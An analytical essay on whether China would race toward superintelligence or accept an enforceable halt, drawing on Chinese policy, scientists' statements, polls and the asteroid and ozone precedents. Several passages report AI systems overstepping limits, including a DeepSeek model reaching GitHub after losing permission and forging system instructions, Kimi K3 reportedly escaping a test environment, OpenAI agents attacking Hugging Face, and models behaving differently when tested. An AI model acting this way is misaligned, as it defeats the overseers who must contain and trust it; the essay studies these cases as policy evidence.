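People who think China is mainly trying to spread the use of AI can point to incentives as well as plans. Local leaders provide companies with offices, some compute and introductions to senior officials. Graylin and colleagues report that these leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek also does not look like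 a Manhattan Project, since it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

There is also evidence of a race. *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) notes that top leaders want China to speed up AI development and rely on its own technology. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model. Investors value the company partly because they expect the state to support it. According to *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville), Tang Jie of Z.ai has gone further than any official, saying that his company's goal is superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

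A shortage of chips would make a country behave in much the same way as a lack of interest in superintelligence. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so it would do well to concentrate on applications whatever its leaders ultimately wanted. A better test of their aims would be how they used a much larger supply of chips. The case that China is racing to build superintelligence would be much stronger if most of the new chips went into a few enormous training runs, and weaker if they went to factories and hospitals.

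China's support for open-weight models seems to favour the less alarming reading, because a government hoping to dominate the world with a secret superintelligence would not want its companies to give away their best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that state support has contributed substantially to these models' success but is not guaranteed to continue. But openness also helps developers who are behind, because it attracts users who might not choose a slightly weaker closed model. About 70% of the modified models on the sharing platform Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

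This policy could change if China took the lead. Xi praised "open source and openness" in July 2026, but ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* explains that this is a broad slogan about sharing, not a commitment to publish every model. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. News agencies also reported in July that officials were considering restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. By late October China had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI doesn't think they will end open-weight releases.

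The evidence best fits a government that mainly wants AI used throughout its economy but doesn't want to fall far behind at the frontier, and at least one company that openly wants superintelligence. This weakens the strongest form of the "but China" objection, that China is certain to race, but doesn't show that Chinese companies would stop if American ones did. Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

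### Whether the Party could stop its developers

In 2020 and 2021 Chinese regulators showed how quickly they could act against rich companies. They stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit. Investors lost enormous sums. The government eased off in 2022, as economic growth weakened.

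The campaign is good evidence that the Party can make its companies obey and will accept high costs for something it cares about. But it served aims that leaders already held, such as control of finance and data. It also targeted services that any official could see on a phone, whereas a company can train a model out of sight.

Beijing has held back AI products too. The Tribune reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules, even though ChatGPT was already famous. The delay was a real sacrifice, but it applied only to the launch, so the companies could continue their research, and the rules were largely about content. The episode shows that Beijing can delay AI products, but not that it would do so out of fear of losing control of AI.

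Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a model for that reason, but this is weak evidence that it never would. Chinese developers have been behind, so they have seldom had to decide whether to build a model more dangerous than any that already existed. The observer in the earlier example saw a 30% chance that Beijing would accept an enforceable halt. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a willing government would have produced a publicly known case by now, and a 1% chance that an unwilling one would have. The lack of any such case should lower the observer's estimate only to 28%.

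The legal power to stop development is less clear than the political power. Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that explicitly lets the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI, which implies that current law doesn't explicitly grant this power. He cites the danger of a superintelligence that threatens human survival, Concordia AI reports. Beijing doesn't seem to be in a hurry to legislate, and in April 2026 state media published two articles arguing against a comprehensive AI law. The Party could act without such a law, as it did against the tutoring companies, but officials would then have no agreed conditions for when to act.

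Several things would make a halt harder to carry out than an order to remove an app:

- **Local governments.** Cities compete for AI companies and give them compute. An official whose promotion depends on growth has a reason to overlook a local company's training run, or to call it something else.
- **Foreign data centres.** Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they reach through partners abroad, according to Graylin and colleagues. Beijing could give orders to the engineers but couldn't easily inspect the machines.
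- **The military.** The armed forces answer to the Party's own leadership, so a civilian regulator like the CAC couldn't stop their projects. Xi could, but he would probably want to know first that the Pentagon had stopped too.
- **Open weights.** At least seven Chinese developers now publish highly capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment that considers them a serious security threat. A halt could prevent the next release, but nobody can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

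The Party could probably stop China's largest companies from releasing new models within days. Stopping all frontier training would take longer and require the Party to monitor compute much more closely. Neither measure would help with a model that was already public.

### What outsiders can't see

The American public learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company. A similar attack in China might stay secret. Colville explains that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but needn't tell the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee disclosure either, but an American victim is freer to speak. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it. Z.ai now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases.

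The problems Chinese companies admit in their technical papers are similar to those American companies have reported. DeepSeek wrote that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub after losing permission to do so, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early training. None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured test environment or attacking an outside organisation. However, The Tribune reports that researchers claim K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment in August.

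Without a public record, outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese models misbehave less or their makers disclose less. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. But based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects it would restrict releases without sharing what had happened. Foreign governments, unaware of the danger, might then mistake the sudden restriction for an attempt to get ahead. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, so outsiders can't count on them to provide the missing information.

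Outsiders can learn even less about classified work from published laws and company papers. A secret project at the frontier would need many chips, and China has few to spare, so the project would probably have to take them from companies that would notice. But nobody outside China knows exactly how many chips it has. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number smuggled in is more than five times its low estimate.

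## What Chinese scientists and the public think, and who reaches the leadership

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have said for years that people could lose control of AI, and some have said that it could end humanity. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. He worried more that concern over those risks would make America move too slowly. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which quotes him, shows that his suspicion was wrong. It is harder to find out how many other Chinese AI scientists share these fears and whether the leadership listens.

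### What the polls measure

The Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to a New York Times article quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that in Stanford's AI Index, more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The Chinese figures differ by at least 16 points, so wording or sampling matters, but both polls show a very large gap between the two countries. The Chinese data are also hard to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the polling company Ipsos supplied its 2025 figures for China separately and may not have published them.

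According to Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83% of Chinese respondents are excited about AI, but 79% say they use AI tools even though they don't always trust them, the highest share in any Asia-Pacific market it covered.

Survey questions about jobs give contradictory results. A University College London survey found that less than 10% of Chinese respondents were worried about AI destroying jobs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). But in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of the Chinese internet users surveyed agreed that AI might replace their own jobs, about the same as in the United States. Part of the difference may be that people can think something might happen without worrying about it. Zilan Qian's *China's Last Bus* suggests another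 reason to read these results cautiously. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and she argues that among them optimism and fear can look the same from outside, since somebody afraid of being left behind may be just as eager to use AI as somebody who loves it.

None of these questions is about catastrophe. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The polls do suggest that Beijing faces little public pressure to slow down.

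One survey did ask about extinction. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. When the students ranked their worries about AI, existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation. They were more concerned about nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics than about AI.

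In *Survey*, 60.7% of the students thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, which is the most relevant result for the "but China" objection. Another 25.7% thought it would be safe whatever the two countries did. Many of China's future officials and engineers study at these universities, but the answers are more than two years old and predate Xi's first public remarks about loss of control. In an online discussion of *Survey*, one of its authors acknowledged that there is much less polling from China than from Western countries.

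Students are a poor substitute for AI researchers and policy scholars, but there seems to be no comparable survey of those groups in China. The best evidence of their views is what a few prominent people have said.

### The scientists who warn

Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has been the most outspoken. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause.

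On 29 April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who studies technology policy, spoke by video at a discussion on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to join Tegmark and Krueger. Sanders asked whether the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Zeng sided with those giving the warnings but gave no estimate of his own, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, because nobody had a practical way to keep it safe.

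This goes further than anything Chinese officials have said, but Zeng isn't against powerful AI in principle. He hopes for a "super altruistic" superintelligence that would live alongside people, and he thinks humans could help bring it about by treating other animals better.

He told Sanders that AI may never be provably 100% safe, but his argument for this is weaker than it sounds. He cited Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof. Their results rule out a general method that could answer every question about every program, but they don't prevent engineers from proving that one carefully limited system has a particular property.

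Xue was more diplomatic. He said that international efforts on AI risk had been "not enough and not very effective", and blamed slow governments, rivalry between the major powers and uncertainty about the risks. He called the idea of an American-Chinese race inaccurate and argued for cooperation, saying that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." But he also described a global race to develop the best model that is also safe and reliable, which wouldn't require anybody to slow down. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue said it tries to balance innovation and safety, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public.

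The event also showed that this kind of agreement may have little influence in Washington. Americans who already distrust Beijing may trust a warning less because a Chinese scientist repeats it. Fox News said Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", the Washington Post called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

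Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, has the most scientific prestige of the group. MIRI quotes his 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and says he called for attention to "existential risks".

### The scientists who hedge, and one who disagrees

Other senior scientists accept that the danger is real but don't conclude that anyone should stop. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research organisation. In 2015 he wrote that a machine "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than humans, though he admitted it could turn out to be an angel or a devil. He signed the 2023 pause letter. But when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether developing AI conflicted with making it safe, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.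 Logogram points out that his academy has not produced much safety research.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, has put more resources into safety. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and ability should improve at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Taken literally, the law would require a laboratory to slow down whenever safety fell behind. Zhou has mainly used it to argue for more safety research, and his laboratory does some of the best in China. Logogram is less impressed by the laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model, which is presented as safe by design, because its training doesn't obviously differ from the usual methods.

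Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s, thinks intelligence and control fundamentally conflict, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. He has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, and that such machines should face restrictions. But he has paid more attention to present problems. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, meaning that neural networks were unreliable and hard to steer. At that time he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

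Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes slowing down. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that fears shouldn't lead to limits that hold it back, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian news agency TASS. But he would restrict systems that could change their own goals or go beyond what their designers intended, an exception that covers much of what Zeng and Yao fear. Gao seems to disagree with them about whether regulators can single out the dangerous systems without slowing everything else.

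Foreigners can easily misread these statements. Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting Party policy in public, and a prominent one may repeat a message from officials. Some may also enjoy being seen as far-sighted. Logogram doubts that the scientists are trying to fool foreigners, because most of the statements it examines were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences.

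Censorship could make Chinese scientists seem more or less worried than they are. A scientist who wanted Chinese laboratories to stop would have good reason to keep quiet, and one who thought the danger was exaggerated might still find it useful to mention loss of control after Xi had done so. But the censorship can't be very strict, since Zeng has called for a stop to superintelligence and still has his job.

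### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have also issued four joint statements through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed all four, and Hinton signed the last three. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

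| Meeting | Chinese signatories besides Yao | What the statement asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Zeng; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zeng, Xue, Huang, Ya-Qin Zhang; Zhang Peng of Zhipu; Li Hang of ByteDance | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
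| Venice, September 2024 | Zeng, Xue; Tang Jie of Zhipu | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees for advanced AI, and money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang; Wei Kai of CAICT; Zhu Yibo of the AI company StepFun | Compulsory safety tests, global red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing statement is the most demanding, and people who ran or worked for Chinese AI companies signed it. This is better evidence than an official's general remark about safety, because the signatories named particular kinds of AI that they said nobody should build.

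Signing didn't bind them, though. Zhang Peng's company, now called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That could break the ban on autonomous self-improvement, depending on how closely people supervise the training. Tang Jie, who wants the same company to build superintelligence, signed in Venice. Western signatories are in a similar position. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Anthropic has continued to build more capable models.

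The statements also can't show how common these views are, because the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously. The same few people also appear elsewhere, so more signed documents don't necessarily mean more supporters. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue, Zhou Bowen and Ya-Qin Zhang on the steering committee of another international report on AI safety.

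### How experts reach officials

Some of these people have access to the government. Xue told Sanders that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee that wrote China's AI governance principles. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the proposed red lines.

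The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in the same city. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues.

In February 2025 China also gained an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng. A Carnegie Endowment study that MIRI cites describes how leading Chinese thinkers built the institute themselves, so its creation is better evidence of what they want than of a decision by Xi. CnAISDA gives them an official-sounding way to deal with foreign institutes and their own government. But it isn't a regulator, and nothing suggests that it could order a company to stop training a model.

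The most direct route to the leadership is a Politburo study session, where an expert lectures the country's top leaders. Gao Wen, the scientist who most clearly opposes slowing down, gave the lecture on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave another in April 2025. Gao's lecture was long before ChatGPT, and its text isn't public, so he may have said nothing about catastrophe.

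Experts can also put stronger ideas into reports that regulators are likely to read. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Concordia AI reports that they proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending dangerous experiments. But official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety.

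The legal scholar Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI has a similar problem. Zhou cites leading AI scientists, so their warnings have reached at least one expert who drafts model laws. He calls the power a "safety valve" and wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. But he concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but its later legislative plans have been vaguer.

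### From a scientists' statement to the Party's journal

The idea that AI might deceive people and resist their control can be partly traced from scientists to official texts. In March 2024 the Beijing statement said that AI must never be able to copy itself, seek power or deceive its makers, and its signatories took it to officials. Six months later TC260's first framework warned that a future AI might copy itself and seek power.

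In July 2025 the Shanghai statement said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. One signatory, Wei Kai, directs the AI institute at CAICT, which is central to setting China's AI standards. His colleague Hu Naying also signed. That November CAICT published a report that listed "alignment resistance" among frontier risks. In September 2026 TC260 added deception to its own list.

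In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Zeng had given a similar warning to the Security Council three years earlier. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

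Ya-Qin Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, "including China", used the IDAIS statements when making policy. But he took part in the meetings himself, and the order of events doesn't prove that the statements influenced policy. Foreign researchers had published the same ideas long before 2024, and TC260 cited industry reports when it described models that cheat and resist shutdown. The strongest evidence of a link is that two people from CAICT signed the Shanghai statement a few months before CAICT published its report, but it isn't clear whether they wrote the relevant passages.

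Officials took up the scientists' description of the danger but not their demand for a ban. CAICT's report shows how this can happen. It ranks risks by likelihood and the maturity of the technology as well as severity, which makes loss of control a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks by chatbots. Under this method, a danger that could kill everyone stays near the bottom of the list until the technology that could cause it is nearly ready, and by then it may be too late to stop it. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down either, and some readers think it gives only the journal's own view.

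Nobody outside the leadership knows whether the Politburo agrees with *Qiushi*, with Gao or with Zeng. Its members don't give candid interviews about AI, and official accounts of its study sessions report Xi's instructions but not the discussion. If one member privately thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophe and another thought the idea was an American trick, their public statements might look the same.

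## The asteroid comparison and earlier shared dangers

Outsiders can't tell what the Politburo believes about AI, so people who hope to persuade it often argue from what any government would do if it learned of a threat to its survival. Their usual example is an asteroid.

### From an asteroid to Beijing

Tegmark opened his 2023 essay by imagining that astronomers had discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that you might expect humanity to "shift into high gear" and send a mission to deflect it. He then cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

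Applied to China, the argument goes like this:

1. Governments act if about half of the relevant experts see at least a 10% chance that an approaching danger will end humanity.
2. Such a danger would kill the leaders of every country, so nationality makes no difference to whether they act.
3. About half of AI researchers see a danger of that size in AI.
4. Therefore China's government will act against it once it has understood the evidence.

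Tegmark wrote only of "humanity" and did not state the claim about nationality. He came closest when he discussed the "But China!" objection under the mocking heading "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first".

Tegmark complained that governments had not acted on AI, and he did not conclude that they would. His title refers to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the asteroid exists. He thought the world was reacting to AI in the same way.

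This is a problem for anyone who uses the asteroid comparison to predict what Beijing will do. By Tegmark's account, AI already met the standard in 2023, yet neither Washington nor Beijing responded urgently. Governments probably give AI researchers' guesses less weight than astronomers' calculations, though perhaps they don't act on expert opinion at all. The survey covered only researchers who chose to answer, and its questions were about machines that nobody had built.

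A 10% risk might not be enough anyway, since in the worked example Beijing would still race if it had much doubt about Washington.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Governments got a little practice at handling an asteroid threat in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile had found 2024 YR4, an asteroid with a slight chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity.

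| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
| --- | --- |
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (European Space Agency) |
| 19 February | 1.5% (NASA) |
| 24 February | 0.004% (NASA) |
| 25 February | 0.001% (European Space Agency) |

NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* reports that the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1%, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. Astronomers weren't surprised when the odds fell sharply within a week. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the odds often rise before they fall to zero because of the way measurements improve.

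Astronomers may know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations shorten the line but don't change the asteroid's path. When the line is 32 Earths long and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observation shortens the line to ten Earths and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

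Two international groups handled the case of 2024 YR4. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA chairs, coordinates observations and warns governments about any asteroid wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which ESA chairs, considers how spacecraft might respond. Both groups become involved when an asteroid is probably wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years (ESA, 2025). 2024 YR4 met these conditions in late January.

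The planning group decided to wait for better data. According to ESA's running account of the case, the group would have sent a recommendation to the United Nations if the asteroid had still met the conditions in late April or early May. No recommendation was needed, because the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the case on 24 February. According to NASA (2026), the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until March 2026, when new observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too.

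The response was quick largely because governments had prepared for it. The UN's space committee had endorsed both groups in 2013, and their members had agreed in advance what odds would trigger a warning, so nobody had to negotiate a threshold while the odds were rising. But no government had to give anything up. The case tested telescopes and committees, and if the odds had stayed high, governments would also have had to decide whether to pay for a mission.

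### China's part

China's space agency joined both groups in 2018, according to a Chinese presentation on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's office for space affairs. Chinese astronomers began following 2024 YR4 in early January 2025, about two weeks after its discovery.

The best evidence for the asteroid argument is how China's state media reported the odds of an impact. *Scientist* (Yan 2025), an article in China Daily, gave NASA's and ESA's latest figures as facts and explained that Chinese astronomers were combining data from around the world. In it, an astronomer at the Purple Mountain Observatory told readers not to panic and set out the international thresholds. Eighteen months later, the same newspaper called American warnings about AI a play for dominance. Chinese officials evidently don't reject every American warning, though a warning is easier to accept when it requires no action.

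Beijing is also spending money on asteroid defence, although no one has found an asteroid that will hit Earth. On 30 June 2026 its space agency announced a network of telescopes on the ground and in space. According to *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* (Jones, 2026), the five-year plan approved in March also mentions a study of a full defence project. China intends to launch a test mission in 2027 that would crash a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its orbit, as NASA did in 2022.

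Sun (2026) writes in *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* that China's target would be about 30 metres wide, compared with 160 metres for NASA's, and that the spacecraft would hit it at about 9 kilometres per second. The plans keep changing. BGR's *China's Asteroid Defense System Is Gearing Up To Deflect Its First Target* names asteroid 2016 WP8, with an impact in 2029, and says China originally had a different target.

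So Beijing will pay to prepare for an uncertain danger to everyone. The Global Times' *China to build near-Earth asteroid warning system as planetary defense* (2026) calls this danger "a common challenge facing all humanity". But hitting a small rock millions of kilometres away also brings China prestige and practice in guiding spacecraft. The South China Morning Post reported that the agency advertising three "planetary defence" jobs while 2024 YR4 was in the news oversees science and industry for national defence. China wants the things it would build for asteroid defence anyway, but restraint in AI would mean not building something it wants.

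### Where the comparison fails

Astronomers with good telescopes can measure an asteroid's orbit for themselves. Scientific American reported that three centres, one American and two in Italy, separately calculated the odds that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth and reached the same general conclusions. On the day the risk peaked, NASA's and ESA's estimates differed by 0.3 percentage points. Both estimates fell when new observations arrived.

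Estimates of AI risk are much further apart. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without extinction. Gao Wen, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, thinks such fears shouldn't slow development. Their views haven't converged, even though they have all watched the same models improve for years.

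Experts also agree on how an asteroid does damage, whereas Axios describes AI "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to disaster, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping control. Two officials who both put the risk at 10% could therefore want different policies. One who worries about terrorists using AI might want to restrict who can use it, while one who worries about AI escaping control might think we have to stop building it.

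Another objection to the asteroid comparison is that AI is profitable. Tegmark anticipated this, and in the film some people also want to keep the asteroid because it is valuable. He answers that superintelligence has enormous benefits only if its makers can control it. That is true, but companies and armies benefit from each more capable model built before superintelligence. A government would have to give up those gains for years without knowing which model would be the dangerous one, whereas astronomers could name the day in 2032 when the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit.

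For the "but China" objection, the most important difference between an asteroid and superintelligence is how many countries have to act. One country with a good enough rocket can deflect an asteroid and keep everyone safe. But if one country holds back from building superintelligence, another can still build it and kill everyone. China could therefore help deflect an asteroid without trusting any other country, but it would need to trust or be able to inspect its rival before giving up superintelligence.

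If the US and Chinese governments were both convinced of the danger, AI would be a much simpler engineering problem for them than an asteroid. Frontier AI depends on expensive chips and a small number of companies, most of them in those two countries, and the two governments can give those companies orders. Nobody can switch off an asteroid, and the methods for deflecting one are barely tested.

### What the 2026 incidents could prove

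In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside computers. The best-known case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents. These incidents are better evidence than a survey of guesses about the future, because they actually happened.

They show that an agent can break rules in pursuit of a goal without being told to, and that a leading company can fail to contain it. But they don't show that a more capable system would be impossible to stop, and OpenAI did contain its agents. An engineer could treat the attack like a plane crash, as a reason to find and fix the fault while continuing development.

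Suppose a Chinese official puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. If an incident like this is twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually escape control as in one where engineers will manage it, the official's estimate should rise to about 6%. For the estimate to pass 9%, the incident would have to be more than three times as likely in the first world, and for it to reach 20%, about eight times as likely. A ratio of two seems more realistic, because careless testing would produce some incidents in either world. Several incidents with the same cause shouldn't move the estimate much more than one incident would.

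Beijing's reaction so far is consistent with a small change of this kind. In September, TC260 listed escapes from test environments among its risks but kept innovation as its first priority. Chinese readers can also blame an American incident on American carelessness. DeepSeek and Moonshot have reported similar, less serious misbehaviour in their own systems. Those reports may be more persuasive in Beijing because Chinese engineers saw the misbehaviour themselves.

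A much worse accident would be harder to explain away. But people who want to prevent a catastrophe can hardly rely on such an accident, and it might persuade each government only that the other was reckless.

### What could play the part of an orbit measurement

For a finding about AI risk to persuade Beijing the way an asteroid's orbit would, Chinese researchers would have to be able to check it on their own models. It would also have to apply to more capable systems that don't exist yet, since everyone agrees that today's can be stopped. Experts in both countries would need to agree beforehand on what the result would mean.

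A trend could come closest to this. Researchers in China and in America might train four models apiece, each with ten times the compute of the last, give them all the best available safety training, and count how often each one disables its own shutdown script. If the rate in both countries rose from 1% to 2%, 4% and then 8%, that would be much more alarming than a single model that did it 8% of the time, because it would suggest that the problem gets worse as models become more capable and that known methods don't fix it. A fall from 8% to 1% would be reassuring.

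Such a test would have to be able to show that the risk is low as well as that it is high. The odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell almost to zero, and people trusted the astronomers who announced this partly because they had used the same method when the odds were rising. A Chinese official has reason to distrust campaigners who can't say what result would make them less afraid.

Even a clear trend in how AI models behave would be weaker evidence than an asteroid's calculated orbit. Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be in seven years because they know the laws of its motion, but nobody knows comparable laws for how AI behaves as it improves, and its abilities sometimes improve suddenly. Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, as TC260 has noted, while observing an asteroid doesn't change its path. Low rates of bad behavior in tests might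 therefore mean either that the models were safe or that they had become better at hiding it.

The experiment also has a practical problem, because finding out whether a more capable model is dangerous requires building one. Researchers could limit the risk by using models well below the frontier, but they would then have to extrapolate further to make predictions about frontier models.

For AI, governments could more easily copy the practice of agreeing on thresholds in advance than the measurement. AI experts could agree now that developers should stop making a model more capable if monitors miss more than a certain share of its attempts to deceive them. The red lines from Shanghai AI Lab and the scientists' Beijing statement are attempts to set such thresholds, but no government has agreed to act on them.

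### The ozone layer

Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that states with very different outlooks have cooperated before on threats such as ozone loss and nuclear proliferation. He argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation could bring Washington and Beijing together over AI. China took part in both earlier efforts, so we can test his argument against its record.

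CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut them. By 1988 scientists had good evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and any country with the right instruments could measure the loss.

China didn't join the Montreal Protocol at first. It used few CFCs per person, wanted many more refrigerators, and argued that the rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1989 it joined an earlier convention that recognised the problem but didn't require cuts. In 1990 the protocol's members created a fund for rich countries to pay poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

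Developing countries also had ten more years to comply, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China ended almost all production in 2007, ahead of the deadline.

There would have been no treaty without the evidence, but China's government had that evidence for several years before it accepted any limits. It accepted them after other countries had offered money and time and made staying out more expensive.

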